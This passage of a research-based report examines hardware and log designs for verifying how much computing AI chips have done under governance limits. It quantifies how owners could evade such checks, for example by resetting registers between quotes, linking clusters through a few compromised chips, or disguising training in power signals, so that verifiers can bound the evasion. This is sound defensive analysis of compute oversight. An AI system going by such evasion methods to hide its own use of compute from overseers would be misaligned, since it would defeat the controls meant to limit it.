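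A developer could still hide earlier work by importing it as if it were ordinary training data. The interlock would therefore hash data from outside, and an auditor would have to confirm that it was what the developer claimed. Alternatively, outside data might be admitted only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay before one run's results could enter another. A developer who chained runs together to reach 10²⁷ operations would need at least 30 months.

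The method for combining counts is much more developed than the method for producing them. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can keep an accurate count for its own accelerator, whether from performance counters, the programs it runs or its power use. Each of these methods has the weaknesses already described, and an error in the local count would carry through to every total.

The enclosure is also unfinished. For checking past use, it would only have to show signs of tampering, which is easier than destroying the chip's secrets when someone breaks in. But it would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from one chip. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. They think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. The prototype they mention measures power at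 high resolution but is far from a complete guard.

### Signed measurements and missing chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is based on an August 2024 workshop, describes a more basic kind of report. A meter on the chip, ideally in a protected part of it, would record clock cycles or another sign of activity. The chip would sign the readings with its own private key, and the verifier would need the matching public key before the measurements began.

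They treat this as a research proposal and leave open which quantity to measure and how to make the meter resist manipulation. To be sure that no chip is missing from the total, a verifier would also need to know which chips were connected during a training run. Encrypting the links between chips could help, because a chip could exchange data only with others that had the right keys.

Even then, someone could evade a limit on the size of a single training run by tampering with a few chips, without extracting thousands of keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a small number of compromised devices could connect clusters that appear to be separate, passing the averaged results of their training between them. Every other chip could report its own work correctly, and the total for all chips would be nearly right, but the verifier would see several permitted runs instead of one that broke the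 limit.

The proposals differ in what they would record and in how much of each already exists:

| Proposal | What it would record | Who would sign | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks spread across the chip | The remaining usage allowance | The authority that issues licences | A detailed circuit design |
| FlexHEG | Operation counts for every contributing chip, or hashes of memory snapshots | The guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power |
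| Adapted performance counters | Operations, memory accesses, traffic and power | Presumably the chip's attestation key | Counters and signing hardware, not yet connected |
| O'Gara and colleagues' signed measurements | Clock cycles or another sign of activity | The chip's own key | A proposal with open research questions |

Baker and colleagues also consider instruments outside the chip. Power meters could estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and inspectors could rerun parts of the declared work to check whether it accounted for the total. This approach could work with AI chips already in use, whereas on-chip logging might require replacing insecure chips. On-chip methods could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but Baker and colleagues expect that both kinds of method could be evaded until much more research is done.

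### Laws, products and treaty proposals

The compute rules that Ansari examined rely on figures that developers report themselves. The United States briefly went further with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on large training runs and large computing clusters, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The order showed that governments could administer such reporting, though Ansari notes that nobody tested the reports' accuracy against deliberate deception. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, focused on verifying where exported chips were, not how much computing they had done.

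Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power and network use to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as "currently deployable", but it doesn't cover chips a company runs for itself, and nobody combines the records of different providers. Nvidia's DCGM software also gives operators detailed information about their clusters. O'Gara and colleagues think such tools would be the easiest option for a friendly operator, but doubt that a government could rely on them to enforce limits without making tampering easy.

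Proposed treaties would require more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five include reporting of compute usage, and three of those also include on-chip verification. The other two would need another way to check the reports, such as inspectors at data centres or cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

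## Which parts of measured boot carry over to a compute usage log?

Designers of a compute usage log could reuse measured boot's event log and the method of signing it, but they would need a separate way to establish that the entries are true.

| Property | In measured boot | In a compute usage log | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Protects the content and order of the measurements | Protects the content and order of usage records | Yes |
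| Log held by an untrusted party | The machine's software keeps the log and hands it over | The owner keeps the log and may prefer to lose it | With a change: missing records count against the owner |
| Signed quotes with nonces | Often one quote after startup | A quote every few minutes, from a key on the AI chip | With a change: a fixed schedule |
| Lifetime of the record | Starts again at each restart | Has to cover months or years | With a change: the verifier also tracks resets |
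| Reference values | List the measurements that the verifier accepts | Nobody can list the right figures in advance | Fails, except for the meter's firmware |
| Source of the entries | Software measures other software before it runs | A meter reports work after the chip has done it | Fails: hardware has to write the entries |
| Owner's incentives | The owner usually wants a true log | The owner may gain from a false one | Fails |

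### What the ledger can keep

The hash chain carries over because the extend operation works the same way on any data. A usage record has a 32-byte hash, just as a boot loader does, and changing either one produces the wrong register value.

An untrusted party can hold the usage log for the same reason, but losing it matters more than in measured boot. If a boot log goes missing, the verifier can have the owner restart the machine and produce another. Restarting an AI chip would not recreate the record of its past use.

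A quote protects only the records that came before it, so a usage log needs quotes at short, regular intervals. With 100,000 chips and a quote every 10 minutes, the verifier would have to send and check about 167 nonces a second, which an ordinary server could manage. Some owners may not want an outsider to send anything into their data centre. Fuchs et al. (2017) drafted a protocol that relies on time instead of an exchange with the verifier, so evidence can leave through a one-way link and the verifier can examine it later. They list secure audit logs among its uses.

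A register that resets at every restart suits measured boot, where the verifier wants to know what the machine is running now. A verifier of usage logs wants a total for the whole year, which it can get by keeping earlier quotes and watching the reset count, or by reading a permanent index if it has no earlier quotes. wolfSSL's programming documentation page *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO* lists the reset count as a 32-bit number, so an owner who reset the TPM once a second would need 136 years to bring the count back to an earlier value.

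### Measuring after the fact

Measured boot measures a program before it can interfere, but a usage log can't copy this protection because a meter can only record work that the chip has already done. By the time the meter writes a record, the owner's program has been running on the chip for a full minute. The meter therefore needs hardware that the program cannot reach, and only the meter should be able to extend the register.

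The owner's incentives make this separation necessary. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China and deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. People willing to build fake servers would probably be willing to falsify a log.

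Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert adversaries, who want to cheat without being caught, and overt ones, who don't mind being caught. A log can deter only covert adversaries. They may risk being caught even years after cheating, because a verifier that develops a better test can apply it to old records. Ansari accepts that a log cannot deter everyone and argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

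### A record every minute

Suppose that each chip writes one 200-byte record a minute. A fixed layout could look like this:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity | 16 | Ties the record to one chip |
| Reset count and sequence number | 16 | Exposes missing records and keeps identical minutes distinct |
| Start and end times | 16 | Show whether the records cover the whole period |
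| Operations in each of eight number formats | 64 | Give the total to compare with a threshold |
| Energy used | 8 | Allows a check on the operations |
| Average clock speed and voltage | 8 | Narrow the range of energy that an operation could have used |
| Memory traffic | 8 | Allows another check on the operations |
| Data sent to and received from other chips | 16 | Suggests whether the chip was part of a larger job |
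| Random number | 32 | Stops anyone from guessing the record from its hash |
| Spare | 16 | Leaves room for later additions |

A year has 525,600 minutes, so each chip would produce about 105 MB of records a year. 100,000 chips would produce about 10.5 TB, which fits on one large hard disk. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which together would produce about 2.1 petabytes a year.

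Signatures could take up more space than the records. A chip that signs a quote every 10 minutes would produce 52,560 signatures a year. With the quantum-resistant method ML-DSA, each signature is about 3.3 KB at the middle security level, for a total of about 174 MB a year per chip.

The extend operation would not slow the chip down. The TPM that Sailer and colleagues tested in 2004 took 5.4 milliseconds per extend. Even at that speed, logging one record a minute would take only 47 minutes of extend operations a year.

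But logging every arithmetic operation is impossible. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete 5.4 trillion of them during one such extend. At 200 bytes per operation, the log for one second of work would take up 200 petabytes.

A designer could instead log every kernel, here meaning a small program that the AI chip runs as one step of a larger job. Petrie and Aarne estimate that logging ten kernels a second would produce 10 kilobytes of data a second. At that rate, the log would grow by about 315 gigabytes per chip per year, 3,000 times as fast as with one record a minute. The 2004 TPM could still keep up, since ten extends a second would occupy it about 5% of the time.

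Collecting the details of each kernel may be harder than storing them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that WAVE, a monitoring method that profiles individual kernels, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Rahman and Tajdari instead read nine of the chip's ordinary counters once a second, which did not measurably slow the work.

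### How much could an owner hide between quotes?

If the meter is accurate, the reset count is reliable and the verifier gets a quote from every chip every 10 minutes, an owner can hide work only by resetting the register before the next quote. A reset erases the evidence of all work since the previous quote, so it can hide at most 10 minutes of work. Several resets between the same two quotes hide no more than that in total, because the next quote covers any work done after the last reset.

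If the owner resets each of 10,000 chips three times, it can hide at most 30 minutes per chip, or 5,000 chip-hours in total. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 1.8 × 10²² operations, or 0.18% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. This limit would roughly double for 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The owner would have to reset each of 10,000 chips about 1,670 times to hide the full 10²⁵ operations in this way. Over a year, that is between four and five resets per chip per day, and the reset counts would include every reset.

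The limit depends heavily on the quotes arriving. In general,

hidden chip-time ≤ chips × resets per chip × (quotes missed in a row + 1) × quote interval

A missed quote is harmless by itself, since the records remain in the chain and the next quote covers them. But if the owner misses several quotes and then resets the register, all the records since the last successful quote lose their protection. For three resets on each of 10,000 chips, the limit grows as follows:

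| Time since the last quote at each reset | Quotes missed in a row | Hidden chip-hours, at most | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 30,000 | 1.1% |
| 1 day | 143 | 720,000 | 26% |
| 1 week | 1,007 | 5,040,000 | 181% |

An hourly write to a permanent index would limit the loss from each reset to an hour, however many quotes the verifier had missed.

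If the verifier counts every unexplained gap in the log as full use, at the peak rate of the fastest number format, the owner can never gain from one. Counting gaps as zero would let the owner reduce its total by creating more of them. Filling each gap with the chip's average use is only a little better, because an owner whose chips average 40% of their peak rate could run them at 90% during the gaps and hide the difference.

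This rule adds little to an honest owner's total if quotes arrive on time. Three power cuts across 10,000 chips would add at most 0.18% of the threshold, or about twice that if the verifier counted the work as 8-bit.

A chip that stops responding altogether is harder to deal with, because it may have failed or its owner may have moved it to a secret site. The charge should continue until an inspector has seen the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar rule in one treaty proposal, under which the owner must switch off any hardware whose use nobody can verify, and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off.

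Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is violating the agreement. An AI agreement could also make non-cooperation itself a violation. Counting gaps in the log against a party is a milder form of the same idea, and it lets the verifier treat a ten-minute power cut differently from a month of missing logs.

### What replaces reference values?

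A verifier can still use reference values to check the meter's firmware. For the figures themselves, it has to ask whether they are plausible. Several checks need little more than arithmetic:

- Each record should begin when the last one ended, and no minute should appear in two records.
- A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second can't do more than 6 × 10¹⁶ in a minute.
- The energy used should fit the number and kind of operations.
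- Chips that train a model in step with one another should have similar records.

A verifier can detect an altered program by its hash. A plausibility check on a usage figure, however, gives only a range, so any false figure within that range will pass.

Business records can narrow the range. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud company estimates how much computing each customer did by multiplying the chip's peak rate, its utilisation (the fraction of that rate it achieves), the seconds of use and the number of chips. The company then checks this estimate against the chip-hours on the customer's bill.

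Utilisation is the weak point in this formula. In 30 days, 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would just pass the EU threshold at 40% utilisation but reach only 78% of it at 30%. Baker and colleagues report that real utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%, so the number of chip-hours sets a ceiling on the work done but is a poor measure of the actual amount. Avellar and Grunewald would let a company use a default figure if it can't measure utilisation. The default would have to be high, or a company with busy chips could reduce its total by not measuring utilisation.

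The verifier must also avoid rejecting accurate records. During training, a chip often repeats a calculation because that is faster than fetching the earlier result from memory. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between the unique operations a training run requires and the larger number the hardware performs. A meter on the chip would count the larger number, so an accurate log could show more operations than the developer estimated. The rules would have to state which count the threshold refers to.

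### How much can a power meter rule out?

An outside power meter is the most obvious independent check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work an owner could hide from a verifier with a perfect power meter. They divided a chip's energy use into declared work, hidden work and overhead such as idle power. The verifier sees only the total, so it can object only if the total exceeds the most energy that the declared work could account for.

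In the paper's measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format. It also varied by a factor of almost two depending on the numbers themselves, because calculations with zeros switch fewer transistors. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An owner who runs the declared work with as little energy as possible can save up to 1.09 picojoules per operation, which is enough for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

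Declared work provides cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it on the chip. The two effects balance when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. Hidden work could then use the remaining 58% and reach 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity, because an A100's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers.

That figure is an upper limit that assumes everything favours the owner at once. Kimpson and colleagues also built real schedules that used the same energy as an honest run, and these hid work worth up to 0.41 of capacity. The true maximum for the A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 if the verifier has only a power meter and knows the declared format.

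The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work, at most, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| Also what the declared work costs in energy, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Also that the hidden work costs as much per operation as a real language-model workload | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was loaded and running throughout | 0.059 |

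Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the owner used, because the chip's voltage, and therefore the energy per operation, changes with the clock speed. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. A usage log could supply the clock speed, but then the power check would no longer be independent of the chip.

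The measurements covered only one model of chip, used its built-in energy counter instead of an outside meter, and did not cover a whole data centre. Even if the lowest limit, 0.059, held for 10,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, an owner could hide 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is nearly twice the EU threshold and about a thousand times as much as three resets per chip could hide. A power meter can therefore expose gross under-reporting, but it can't replace an accurate count.

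Power readings are more useful for identifying what kind of work the chips are doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the same researchers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) look for the rhythm that appears when many chips repeat the steps of a training run together. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when a meter read the whole facility's power at least twice a second.

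Of the eight ways tested to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. At its strongest, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the owner also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model with the disguise. A verifier could use the method to check whether work the owner had labelled "inference" was really training.

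### What would the log reveal about the owner's business?

The signals that help a verifier would also interest a competitor. Minute-by-minute records could show when a developer started a large training run, how many chips it used and how often the run failed. The mix of number formats might suggest which training methods the developer had adopted. For a company that serves customers, the records would show how demand changes during the day and with a new product.

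Finer records reveal more about what a chip is computing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings. From these recordings alone, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Using readings taken once a second, Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

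Logging one total per minute would obscure the short patterns within each training step, though the average power and utilisation would still reveal some information. It would also be too coarse for the facility test, which needs at least two readings a second. Log designers have to balance making records easy to check against making them safe to share, and one total per minute is a compromise that favours secrecy.

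Limiting who sees the records is another way to protect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out requirements for a device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier would receive only hashes, and the owner could confirm that the device computed and sent them correctly. For routine checks of a usage log, the owner could similarly keep the records and send out only signed register values, which would commit the owner to a history without disclosing the figures.

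But hashes can't be added up, so the records themselves have to be read at some point. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, whose inspectors examine the logs of monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision. Petrie and Aarne's guard processor could instead check the records and certify only that the owner had followed the rule, so the records would never leave the device. This option reveals the least, but the verifier then depends entirely on the guard's software. The owner should still have to preserve the records so that they can be rechecked if that software turns out to be faulty.

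### Identity and quantity

A sceptic could object that measured boot is a poor model for a usage log because a boot log records which software was loaded, whereas a usage log records how much a chip was used. A verifier can check a boot loader's hash against the hash of the genuine boot loader. A usage figure of 30 hours has no such reference value, and the chain would protect a false figure just as it would a true one.

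Measured boot does two jobs, and the objection applies to only one of them. A verifier uses the chain to establish that nobody has changed the history, and reference values to judge whether the history is acceptable. The objection applies to the reference values, but the chain works equally well for numbers. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, built a log of this kind for hardware benchmarks. It ties each published figure by its hash to the observation behind it and keeps the records in an append-only structure. An auditor can check the records offline without trusting whoever produced them.

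Alpay and Başaran added separate tests, rather than relying on hashes, to show that the figures were right. One of them checks matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the auditor picks a random list of numbers and multiplies it by B and then by A. The result should equal the same list multiplied by C. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ten such checks need about 0.3% as many operations as repeating the whole multiplication, and a wrong product has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten.

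A test like this can show that the owner did the work it declared, but it can't show that the chip did nothing else. It gives only a lower limit on use, and a rule against large training runs needs an upper limit. The objection is therefore right about the source of the figures. Measured boot can't make an inaccurate meter accurate, so the designers would have to prove the meter's accuracy by other means, such as laboratory tests on chips that inspectors choose at random.

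The verifier of a usage log still has to know which chip the meter is in and which firmware the meter runs. A boot log can identify the firmware directly, so the first usage record after each restart could contain a hash of the boot registers, like the boot aggregate that opens IMA's list. The verifier would accept the figures that follow only if the meter was running approved firmware.
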